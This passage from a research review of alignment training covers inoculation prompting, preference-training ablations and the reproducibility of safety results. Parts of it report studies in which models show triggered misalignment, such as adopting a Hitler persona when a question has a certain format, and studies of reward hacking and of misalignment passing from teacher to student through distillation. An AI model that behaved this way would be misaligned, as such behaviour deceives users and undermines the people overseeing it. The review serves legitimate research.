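A serious limit of inoculation is that prompts can still trigger the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated against it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that lead it to identify as Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so unless a system prompt was present. Restoring that instruction brought the rate close to 100%, and telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in some runs. The model had apparently learned to respond to instructions of this kind regardless of what they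 asked for.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness when the instruction is an invented word. The misalignment score on familiar tasks was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with a prompt that mentioned quarantine, a near-synonym of the invented word.

The source of the training responses also matters. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to the same 6,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set with an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with that prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. This fits the mechanism, because a model's own responses are already probable under the instruction that produced them, so the model has less to learn from them. DeepSeek-V3.1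 benefited similarly from training on its own responses, but Qwen3-32B did not. All of the responses were generated before training, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of generating new ones during training.

Including reasoning text in the training data can help too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's wrong answers, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4%. It fell to 3.1% when the data included Qwen's reasoning, which often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

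### When the first steps mislead

Developers often judge a change to the reward model from a short trial run, which assumes that training will continue in the direction it began. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how long this assumption holds. They took six 1.7-billion-parameter policies that had already trained for 600 steps and trained each for another 200 steps with edited reward models, which gave more or less reward for features such as headings, lists and closing summaries.

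Before these runs, they forecast how much the average amount of each feature would change:

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the amount of the feature in a response, $\Delta r$ is the change in that response's reward, and the covariance is taken over different responses to the same prompt. If reward increases most for the responses with the most headings, the policy should write more headings. Early in training, $\kappa$ is about the learning rate times the number of steps, so the training procedure determines how far the policy moves. The KL penalty matters only later, and $\kappa$ is $1/\beta$ once the policy reaches the optimum.

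The measurements agree with the early part of this account. The initial speed of change hardly depended on $\beta$. After 200 steps, $\kappa$ was between 41 and 49 for the main features, well below $1/\beta$, which was 200. In longer runs, the response levelled off below the theoretical optimum. Wang and colleagues suspect that an additional, implicit penalty in the optimisation causes this.

The formula gave the right direction for all 20 feature changes on which the forecasts for the six policies agreed, and explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length. It did less well on reward hacking, measured as the gap between the original reward model's score and that of stronger judges. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the edits by their effect on this gap almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The observed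 ranking had also reversed from the earlier steps, so a developer who chose an edit after 30 steps would probably have chosen badly.

This seems to happen because a fixed reward model gives a policy different incentives as the policy changes. The covariance depends on the policy's responses, which change during training. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariance after 400 steps under a reward model that rewarded formatting less, the incentive had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another. The policies that had moved furthest from their starting point also tended to show the largest late rise in the gap, although this analysis was exploratory.

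The reversal did not occur when Wang and colleagues replaced the original reward model with three others, two trained on more data and one built on Llama. The ranking after 30 steps still held after 200. These results all come from one small family of policies, and runs that differ at step 200 might still converge later. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers recompute the covariance from fresh responses at a later checkpoint, especially after an edit that reduces the reward for something the policy already does often.

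## How the ingredients change one another's effects

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the changes to the reward model that looked best after 30 training steps tended to look worst after 200. The effect of the reward model therefore depended on the length of training, which statisticians call an interaction. To detect an interaction, researchers need a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of options for two or more ingredients. Most alignment studies vary one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, so they can't show whether its effect would hold if the others changed.

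### Main effects and interactions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) give one of the clearest small examples in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained several models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's existing responses (off-policy) or responses sampled from the model itself (on-policy), and labelled both kinds of pair with the same preference model. The table shows the gain in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and for Zephyr-7B, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

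| Starting model | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.14 | 9.45 | +6.31 |
| Zephyr-7B | 12.65 | 5.58 | −7.07 |
| Average | 7.90 | 7.52 | −0.38 |

The *main effect* of an ingredient is its effect averaged over the choices for the other ingredients. For on-policy data, it is −0.38 points, or practically zero. The *interaction* is how much the effect changes from one row to the other, which is 6.31 − (−7.07), or 13.38 points. The source of the responses matters a great deal for both models, but a developer who knew only the average would conclude that it hardly matters.

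With more than two choices per ingredient, researchers usually split each score into four parts. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables, uses this form:

$$A_{dm} = \mu + a_d + b_m + c_{dm}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, $a_d$ is the main effect of dataset $d$, $b_m$ is the main effect of starting model $m$, and $c_{dm}$ is the interaction, which is whatever remains. For Llama with on-policy data, the score is 7.705 − 0.190 − 1.410 + 3.345 = 9.45. If every combination occurs equally often, the squares of the last three terms, summed over all scores, add up to the total variation. In this example the interaction accounts for 85% of it, the starting model for 15% and the dataset for 0.3%.

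Whether two ingredients appear to interact can also depend on the unit of measurement. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images as well as text. When the reward checked only the form of the answer, 42.6% of a 2-billion-parameter model's answers were reward hacking, compared with 18.3% of a 32-billion-parameter model's. When the reward also compared the answer with a reference, the rates were 25.5% and 11.9%. Measured in percentage points, model size and reward appear to interact, because the larger model's rate was 24.3 points lower under the first reward and 13.6 points lower under the second. In relative terms, its rate was 57% and 53% lower, so the two ingredients acted almost independently. A reversal such as the one between Llama and Zephyr is harder to dismiss, because it remains under any change of unit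 that keeps the scores in order.

Sun and colleagues attribute the reversal to how far alignment has progressed. They suggest that a model first needs varied responses, which other models supply, and later needs good responses, which it can write itself. Zephyr's second round of training supports this, because the best source of data changed while the model family stayed the same. After one round on off-policy pairs, Zephyr gained 12.51 points from its own responses and only 3.00 from more off-policy pairs. Phi-2, a smaller Microsoft model, fits the early stage only loosely, since it gained 0.16 points from off-policy pairs and lost 1.60 with its own responses.

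*InCo-DPO* (2025) found a similar pattern in other models. Off-policy responses worked better for a lightly trained Mistral model, while on-policy responses worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. The paper attributed Mistral's result to the higher quality of the off-policy responses, which came from a Qwen model, rather than their variety. Both studies may have found the same interaction and explained it differently.

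### Four datasets and five objectives

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of their four datasets with each of five objectives, making 20 combinations. The objectives were DPO, the paired version of KTO, APO-zero, APO-down and plain supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Each run lasted 18 passes through the data, and they saved a checkpoint after every pass.

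Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, whose model rankings closely match human judgement. They used two versions with different questions, from June and August 2024. Before training, the model scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the best checkpoint's gain in percentage points, first for June and then for August. The best objective for each dataset is in bold.

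| Dataset | DPO | KTO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 / 4.30 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 0.80 / 4.65 | **2.70 / 4.80** |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 / 5.20 | 2.45 / 5.05 | 0.65 / 4.20 | **4.65 / 5.35** | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| CLAIR | 0.55 / 5.05 | 2.15 / 4.65 | 0.95 / 2.70 | **7.65 / 5.95** | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.20 / 2.25 | **2.45 / 5.05** | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

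APO-zero trained on CLAIR data gave the best result, a gain of 7.65 points that closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. APO-down made the model worse on the same data but was the best objective for the off-policy data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had expected the best objective to differ between the datasets, because GPT-4 Turbo's revisions are mostly better than what Llama writes, while most of the preferred responses in the off-policy data came from weaker models. However, APO-down's lead over APO-zero on the off-policy data was small, at 1.90 points in June and 0.15 in August.

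The reversal between supervised fine-tuning and APO-zero is much larger. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to APO-zero raised the score on CLAIR by 6.70 points in June and 3.25 in August, but lowered it on Stronger Preferred by 4.15 points in June and 9.90 in August. The rule for choosing an APO loss doesn't predict this. GPT-4 Turbo's responses are better than Llama's in both datasets, so the rule should favour APO-zero in both.

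Geng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning did harm and DPO helped on weak data. But on Stronger Preferred, where the preferred responses came from a much better model, supervised fine-tuning helped and DPO did harm. A developer therefore can't rank the two objectives without knowing how good the preferred responses are compared with the model's own, and what else distinguishes them from the rejected ones.

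### Splitting the variation

The formula above can split the 20 scores if objectives take the place of models. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not publish such a split, so the shares below are calculated from the scores in the journal version of their paper.

| Scores used | Dataset | Objective | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, all four datasets | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| August, all four datasets | 38% | 4% | 58% |
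| June, without Stronger Preferred | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| August, without Stronger Preferred | 12% | 38% | 50% |

The choice of data seems to matter much more than the choice of objective when all four datasets are included, but the objective seems to matter more when the Stronger Preferred dataset is excluded. Each share depends on the range of options the researchers included, and one unusually harmful dataset is enough to make data look dominant. The remainder is the most stable share, staying between 41% and 58%.

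With only one run per combination, the remainder mixes interaction with noise. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar split, also with one run per combination, and notes that any interaction ends up in the error term. That study did not need repeated runs because its models' outputs were deterministic, but training results vary with the seed.

A large remainder can arise by chance, so it is not by itself evidence of interaction. If all 20 scores were random draws, the dataset would account for 16% of the variation on average, the objective for 21% and the remainder for 63%, because most of the independent differences among 20 scores belong to the remainder. The dataset's actual share is well above 16%, but the objective's is below 21%, so the scores are not evidence that any objective is better on average. The objective with the highest average also changed,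 from APO-zero in June to KTO in August.

For noise to explain the whole remainder, repeated runs would need a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. This is possible, since Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found standard deviations of 0.6 and 2.3 points between seeds in two sets of DPO runs on arithmetic problems. The remainders for the 20 combinations on the June questions correlate at 0.63 with those on the August questions, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain all of the remainder. Chance in training still could, because both tests used the same 20 runs.

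Taking the best of 18 checkpoints also inflates the scores. Even if 18 independent checkpoints differed only by chance, the best would score about 1.8 standard deviations above their average. In June, APO-zero on CLAIR gained an average of 2.93 points across all checkpoints, compared with 7.65 at the best one. Using averages instead of best scores raises the remainder to 50% in June and 64% in August. It also changes one winner, since APO-down then beats APO-zero on the on-policy data in both months.

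Errors in the published scores make little difference. The preprint by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues gives the same June scores for supervised fine-tuning on CLAIR and on the on-policy data. The journal version corrects the best CLAIR score from 0.65 to 0.95. It still lists the best off-policy score for supervised fine-tuning in June as −1.95, which is impossible because that run's average is −1.63. If the correct value is +1.95, the shares become 43%, 13% and 44%.

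### Similar curves, different models

CLAIR and Stronger Preferred gave very different results, although the probabilities of their responses followed similar curves during training. The curves start out similar because Llama wrote the rejected responses in both datasets and GPT-4 Turbo supplied the preferred ones, so Llama initially gives the rejected responses a high probability and the preferred ones a low probability. The curves stay similar because every loss that compares the two responses rewards a wider margin, and the model can use any difference between the responses to widen it.

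Each curve sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so it doesn't show which tokens caused a change. If the log-probability of a preferred response rises by 10, most of that rise might come from a corrected number and a clearer explanation in a CLAIR pair, but from dozens of small shifts towards GPT-4 Turbo's phrasing and layout in a Stronger Preferred pair. The loss and the curve would be the same in both cases, but only the first change would improve answers to the questions in MixEval-Hard.

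Supervised fine-tuning on Stronger Preferred used the same GPT-4 Turbo responses and improved the model, so imitating them was not harmful. The losses occurred with objectives that also compared them with Llama's own responses. When two responses share little text, training against the rejected one lowers the probability of everything in it, including much that was correct. A CLAIR revision keeps most of Llama's response, so less correct text is likely to lose probability.

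After training on CLAIR, the successful model also still gave the rejected responses a higher probability than the preferred revisions. Training had moved it towards the revisions and made the margin positive, but not by enough to overcome Llama's initial preference for its own wording. This account is an inference, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not measure which differences each model learned.

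### Experiments with repeated runs

Repeated runs can separate interaction from noise. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code and insecure-code runs can be used to check whether the effect of the data depends on the starting model, because 11 of their 12 open models have complete results for two seeds. In a calculation from these results, 91% of the variation in the alignment difference between the secure-code and insecure-code copies was between models, and 9% was between seeds of the same model. If the starting model made no difference, the share between models would be about 48% on average. That share is still 85% without DeepSeek-V3.1, which had by far the largest effect.

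The effect of insecure code therefore varies between starting models by more than chance would explain. The experiment doesn't show which property of the model is responsible. Two seeds also give only a rough estimate of noise. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the effect was 0.33 with one seed and −0.37 with the other.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, tested data against objectives with three seeds per combination. They trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 preference pairs, using five objectives and four kinds of target. An ordinary target treats the preferred response as certain to be better. A soft target gives it a probability, such as 96%, so that some pairs can count as clearer than others. The researchers compared ordinary targets with three kinds of soft target:

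- *Intact* targets kept each pair's own probability.
- *Uniform* targets gave every pair from the same source the average probability.
- *Reassigned* targets kept all the probabilities but shuffled them among pairs from the same source.

The accuracy of every soft-target model was within one percentage point of that of the models with ordinary targets. To find differences that accuracy would miss, the researchers edited responses by changing their length or adding positive or agreeable phrases, and measured how much the reward changed. A smaller change suggests that the reward depends less on such features. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the reward changed less with uniform targets than with intact ones, by 3.0% of the average margin between responses. Under a loss that adapts its margin to each pair, it changed less by 6.7%. Under a loss that corrects for the distance between the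 responses' internal representations, it changed more with uniform targets, by 3.3%.

Although one data effect in this experiment reversed with the objective, another held under all five objectives. Intact targets preserved wider margins between preferred and rejected responses than reassigned targets did, by 6.4% to 9.5%. Lin and colleagues repeated this comparison under the Bradley-Terry loss with three shuffles and three seeds, and all nine results had the same sign. They did not train any policies with the reward models.

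Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the data from the source of the training signal. They made a teacher model misaligned on one task and topic, such as medical advice, then trained a student from the same starting model on harmless prompts. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, so the researchers could keep the same teacher and change the text on which it supervised the student, using, for example, mathematics problems or responses written by another model.

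The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined the tasks and topics on which that misalignment was strongest. Substantial transfer therefore requires both a misaligned teacher and text that transmits its misalignment. Misalignment also transferred more strongly when the student wrote its own responses and the teacher only scored their tokens than when the student did supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Inspecting the training text alone would miss the added risk from the training method.

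In another experiment, they pretrained a small model on artificial data, then trained it on misaligned responses to one task. The misaligned behaviour spread further if the model had already learned that task well during pretraining. This comparison covered only six tasks, but it links the effect of the data to what the model already knew.

### The argument for joint determination

These experiments support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

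1. Many different models fit the same training signal equally well.
2. The starting model and the path of training determine which of them a developer gets.
3. Changing one ingredient can reverse the effect of another.
4. Therefore, no ingredient predicts a model's behaviour by itself.

The objective from which DPO derives has a unique optimum for a known reward. This doesn't contradict the first premise, because a finite set of pairs leaves the reward for other responses open and, as *C2-DPO* points out, doesn't even determine the two probabilities in a single pair. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the source of the responses changed the result by more than 6 points for both Llama and Zephyr, in opposite directions. Under ideal conditions it would have made no difference, since the same preference model labelled both datasets.

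The ideal solution also supports part of the conclusion. In log-odds, the contributions of the starting model and the data add up. But $\beta$, which is part of the objective, divides the difference in reward, so the effect of the data depends on the objective even when the optimum is unique. The final odds therefore depend on the starting model, the data, and the objective.

The best evidence against the second premise concerns the training path. Sun and colleagues changed the order of two whole rounds of training. Zephyr reached a win rate of 33.3% when it trained on off-policy data first and its own responses second, but only about 22% in the opposite order. This isn't a pure test of order, because Zephyr's own responses differed depending on when it generated them. Zhang and colleagues varied only the learning-rate schedule, and the schedules they tried seemed to affect how far training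 went but not where it led.

A practical developer might doubt that these reversals matter much. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that Ivison and colleagues got an 8% improvement from better preference data and only 2.5% from replacing DPO with PPO. Pan and colleagues also found that better preferred responses consistently improved DPO's results. Li ranks model size first, with an effect of about 50 points, then the type of training (about 10) and the loss function (about 1). In 100 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, no alternative to DPO significantly outperformed it.

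This is good advice for someone choosing among similar losses, but it doesn't show that interactions are small. Pan and colleagues held the objective fixed at DPO, so their main comparisons could not reveal one. Li's figures measure accuracy on school mathematics, which depends strongly on how answers are formatted. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict format rules and 62.9% under flexible ones. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% under the strict rules, so much of the gap between the two models' strict scores reflects format rather than mathematical ability. SimPO also scored 11.5 points below DPO in the 100 runs, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of about 1 point for the loss. In the same study, the ranking of the losses changed with model size, which is an interaction.

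Li's experiment could not fully explain that change. The largest models were trained with LoRA, a method that updates only small added layers, while most of the smaller ones were trained in full. Li tested both methods at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but lacked the resources for full training at 7 billion. Without that fourth combination of method and size, the comparison can't show whether LoRA affects the larger model differently.

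The conclusion also seems too strong for D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment to support on its own, since it used a single 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 and one run per combination. The later experiments, with different models and repeated runs, are stronger evidence that interactions are real, though they do not show that every effect is unstable. Askin and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on good responses from almost any task and topic restored its alignment, whichever task had caused the problem. A developer could reasonably rely on an effect like that without knowing every other ingredient. The conclusion is therefore safest when read as a warning that a result may not carry over to a new combination.

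None of these studies varied the data, objective, starting model and procedure together, with repeated runs of each combination. Testing every combination of four datasets, five objectives and three starting models, with three seeds each, would take 180 runs, and testing two learning rates would double that. Li completed about 240 runs in roughly 235 hours of processor time on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so computing time is not the main obstacle for small models and short runs.

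## Whether alignment results can be reproduced

Repeated runs can show that an effect is larger than chance would produce, but an effect that appears with every seed may still disappear on another model or test. Researchers who say they have reproduced a result may have done any of five different checks.

| What researchers change | What they learn if the result holds |
|---|---|
| Nothing (they repeat the run or its evaluation) | Text sampling and hardware differences did not cause it |
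| The seed | It does not depend on one order of the data or one set of random starting values |
| The starting model or its size | It is not peculiar to one model |
| The training data | It comes from the method and not from one dataset |
| The evaluation | The model's behaviour changed, and not only its score on one test |

A result can pass most of these checks and still fail one. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on answers to American opinion surveys. They mixed the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in 11 proportions. On questions that the training covered, the models agreed with whichever group supplied most of the training answers more often than its share of those answers would predict.

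The standard deviation across three seeds was only 0.012 to 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern also held when training started from instruction-tuned models and when the researchers added up to five times as many general-knowledge questions. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned, in part, to choose certain option numbers. A developer who kept the original test format would have mistaken some of this behavior for a political preference.

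### Repeating pretraining

Even an exact repeat can produce a different model, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order and tiny rounding errors build up over a long run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for safety. They used 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, which another project had pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They trained each base model twice, using the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO but different seeds, and sent the resulting 150 models about 3,200 prompts designed to get around refusals.

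Two models that differed only in the seed of this later training failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the pretraining data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. Even when the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the correlation was only 0.844. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that reward models agreed more often when they shared a pretraining seed. Most alignment studies start from one published checkpoint and vary only the later seed, so they can't detect the larger variation that comes from pretraining.

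The pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in how often models failed, the pretraining run 32% and the later seed 19%. Even so, comparing two datasets using one model from each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per dataset.

### Twenty losses and five seeds

Li's March 2026 study applies several of the checks to preference training. It uses OXRL, a framework in which 51 training algorithms share the same code for loading models, supplying data and scoring answers. The roughly 240 runs started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models wrote their own preference pairs for the training problems in GSM8K, and most of the tests also used GSM8K.

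In 100 of the runs, Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds each. Even if no variant differed from DPO, 19 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 62% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or 0.0026.

Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO by this standard, and it scored 11.5 points lower. The two best variants were ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, and DPO-Positive. They scored 4.1 points (p = 0.013) and 3.9 points (p = 0.019) above DPO, but neither difference was significant by the same standard.

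This does not establish that the other 18 variants are equal to DPO. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but the standard deviation between the DPO runs was 2.3 points. With that much spread, a variant would need a true advantage of more than 5 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. The results also depend on which correction is used. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among reported findings. If it were applied to Li's p-values, both ORPO and DPO-Positive would count as better than DPO at a limit of 10%, but neither would at 5%.

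### A ranking that changed with size and scoring

Li also compared types of training across model sizes. The table shows accuracy in percent. MATH is a set of 5,000 competition problems. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, and flexible scoring accepts other formats too.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B, strict | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
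| GRPO variant | **58.00** | 26.58 | – | – |
| SFT | 54.36 | **27.04** | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 52.24 | – | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 | 83.85 | **84.99** |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 | **85.82** | 80.97 |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, under strict scoring. Under flexible scoring, it came fourth out of five at 7 billion, and DPO came first. Much of the reversal therefore depends on answer format. Li acknowledges that format contributes, but still attributes the reversal mainly to model size.

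The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 19.33 points on GSM8K to 0.54 on MATH. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. The MATH scores fit that conclusion, but their order is very weak evidence of which method is better, because a score of 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the whole gap.

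### Three seeds, one model

Li discovered after the main experiments that changing the seed had no effect on most of the supervised and preference runs. OXRL uses the software library PyTorch, where the component that orders the training examples uses a seed of 0 unless the program supplies another. OXRL did not supply one, so runs with different seeds processed the same examples in the same order and ended with identical models. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

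To correct this, Li passed the seed to that component and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each. DPO now scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below its original score. SimPO's new scores, which ranged from 36.85% to 41.09%, were also all below its original 43.44%. The ranking of the five methods stayed the same.

The correction did not cover every result. At 7 billion parameters, the reported standard deviations are still zero, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO rests on what is effectively one run of each. At 3 billion, Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 points for DPO from two runs that scored 16.45% and 12.43%, although the usual formula for a sample gives 2.84. In the 100-run comparison, 12 of the 20 loss functions ended training with exactly the same loss value for all five seeds, yet accuracy varied between seeds for every loss function. This is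 hard to explain, because identical models should give identical answers when, as here, they always choose the most probable token. It is therefore unclear how many independent runs the comparison contains.

The study has other limits. Li worked alone and used one model family. Shao and colleagues found that this family's mathematics models can improve even from random rewards. Li also used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO and SimPO. SimPO divides by response length, which makes its signal 100 times weaker for a response of 100 tokens, so its poor scores may reflect the setting rather than the loss. On AlpacaEval 2, Cho and colleagues list higher length-corrected scores for SimPO than for DPO with all four of their starting models, although DPO had the higher uncorrected win rate with one of them. Above all, a school mathematics problem has one right answer, so Li's results provide little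 evidence about honesty, refusal or other behaviour where people disagree about what is right.

### How far safety scores move

Emergent misalignment appeared with only one of two seeds in three models, which suggests that safety scores can vary considerably between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two collections of harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination. They sent each model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and recorded the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

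Some of that difference came from randomness in how the models generated their answers. When the researchers removed this randomness, the seeds still gave different scores. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the main finding held. Less obvious findings were less reliable. More random sampling made the Llama models more harmful on average, but a researcher who had trained only one model could have concluded the opposite.

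The variation also depends on what a test measures. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), models trained with the same recipe but two different seeds differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in how often they gave unsafe answers, but by up to 8 points in how often they refused harmless requests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points over three seeds. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points when models answered the same safety test five times without any retraining.

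Small tests make alignment results harder to reproduce. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 20% and 40% from two runs of the same configuration. The test had ten prompts, so the difference was two responses. With so few prompts, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

### Weak baselines

Unreliable scores do the most damage when researchers compare a new method with a baseline that is weaker than it should be. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published mathematics models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. One of their tests was AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition in which each correct answer adds 3.3 points. A model's score could vary by up to 15 points between sampling seeds and by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

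The new tests did not reproduce many of the published gains. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported large improvements from reinforcement learning. In the new tests, these models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for their starting model, and the standard deviations were between 4.6 and 7.7 points. Only one of the nine reinforcement-learning models built from this starting model improved reliably across benchmarks. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning of stronger models were more reliable, including on a newer competition.

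Other gains were real but less impressive compared with a stronger baseline. One reinforcement-learning method raised the MATH-500 score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 64.3% to 76.9%, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.9%.

Random selection can also be a strong baseline. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and active selection of preference pairs for an online form of DPO in which a judge model labels the pairs. The active method chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest implicit reward margins. Random selection gave similar win rates, and active selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long.

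However, random selection was less stable with one small model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, the model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.55 points under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Under active selection, it rose by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. A few collapsed runs probably explain the difference. For example, three hypothetical runs with changes of 0, 0 and −28 points would have nearly the same average and spread as the random selection runs. A researcher who used only one seed could therefore have seen either no harm from random selection or a large drop in accuracy.

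The judge also affected the results. Policies trained with a weak judge could win more than 90% of that judge's comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points.

### Effects larger than the noise

Some results do hold across seeds. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a text from the internal state that the text produces in a language model. They ran supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO with five seeds. DPO improved the recovery of a text's general meaning by 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the recovery of details by 0.070. The standard deviations of these gains were 0.010 and 0.009, so random variation in training can't explain them. But the task has little to do with values, and because the same Qwen model provided the rewards for DPO and scored the results, the experiment doesn't show how large the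 gains would be under another judge.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared how much training changes a model's internals with how much repeated runs differ. The researchers recorded which internal features of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model tend to be active together and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They measured the distance between two models as the share of the models' combined links found in only one of them.

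| Training | Distance from the starting model | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 5.7–6.2% | 3.4–3.8% |
| DPO, 29 steps | 3.2–3.6% | 3.0–3.3% |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 3.4–3.9% | 3.5–3.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning changed the model clearly more than changing the seed did, and the researchers found the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO's effect was barely distinguishable from run-to-run variation, and GRPO's was not distinguishable. Researchers who ran each method only once would have attributed a change of more than 3% to each.

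The researchers also prove that such a comparison with $k$ runs can't give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the effect looks. Four runs can reach only 0.2, and reaching 0.05 would take 19. They rely instead on the size of the effect and its appearance in a second model. Hardware also affected their results. They had earlier found signs that DPO's effect grew with the number of steps, but the measurements came from more than one type of processor. When they repeated all the measurements on one type, the trend disappeared and they withdrew the claim.

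Small differences between similar methods are the least reliable results. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning suppressed a model's written reasoning with both seeds, but which of two remedies worked better depended on the model and the task. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a gain of 0.82 points in preference training that appeared with all three seeds. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if two methods were equally good, one of them would still come out ahead with all three seeds a quarter of the time.

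### How many seeds a 1-point gain needs

Suppose that a new method raises accuracy by 1 point and that the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points for both the new method and the old one. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% threshold. With $s$ for the standard deviation and $\delta$ for the gain, the number of seeds per method is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 4}{1} \approx 63$$

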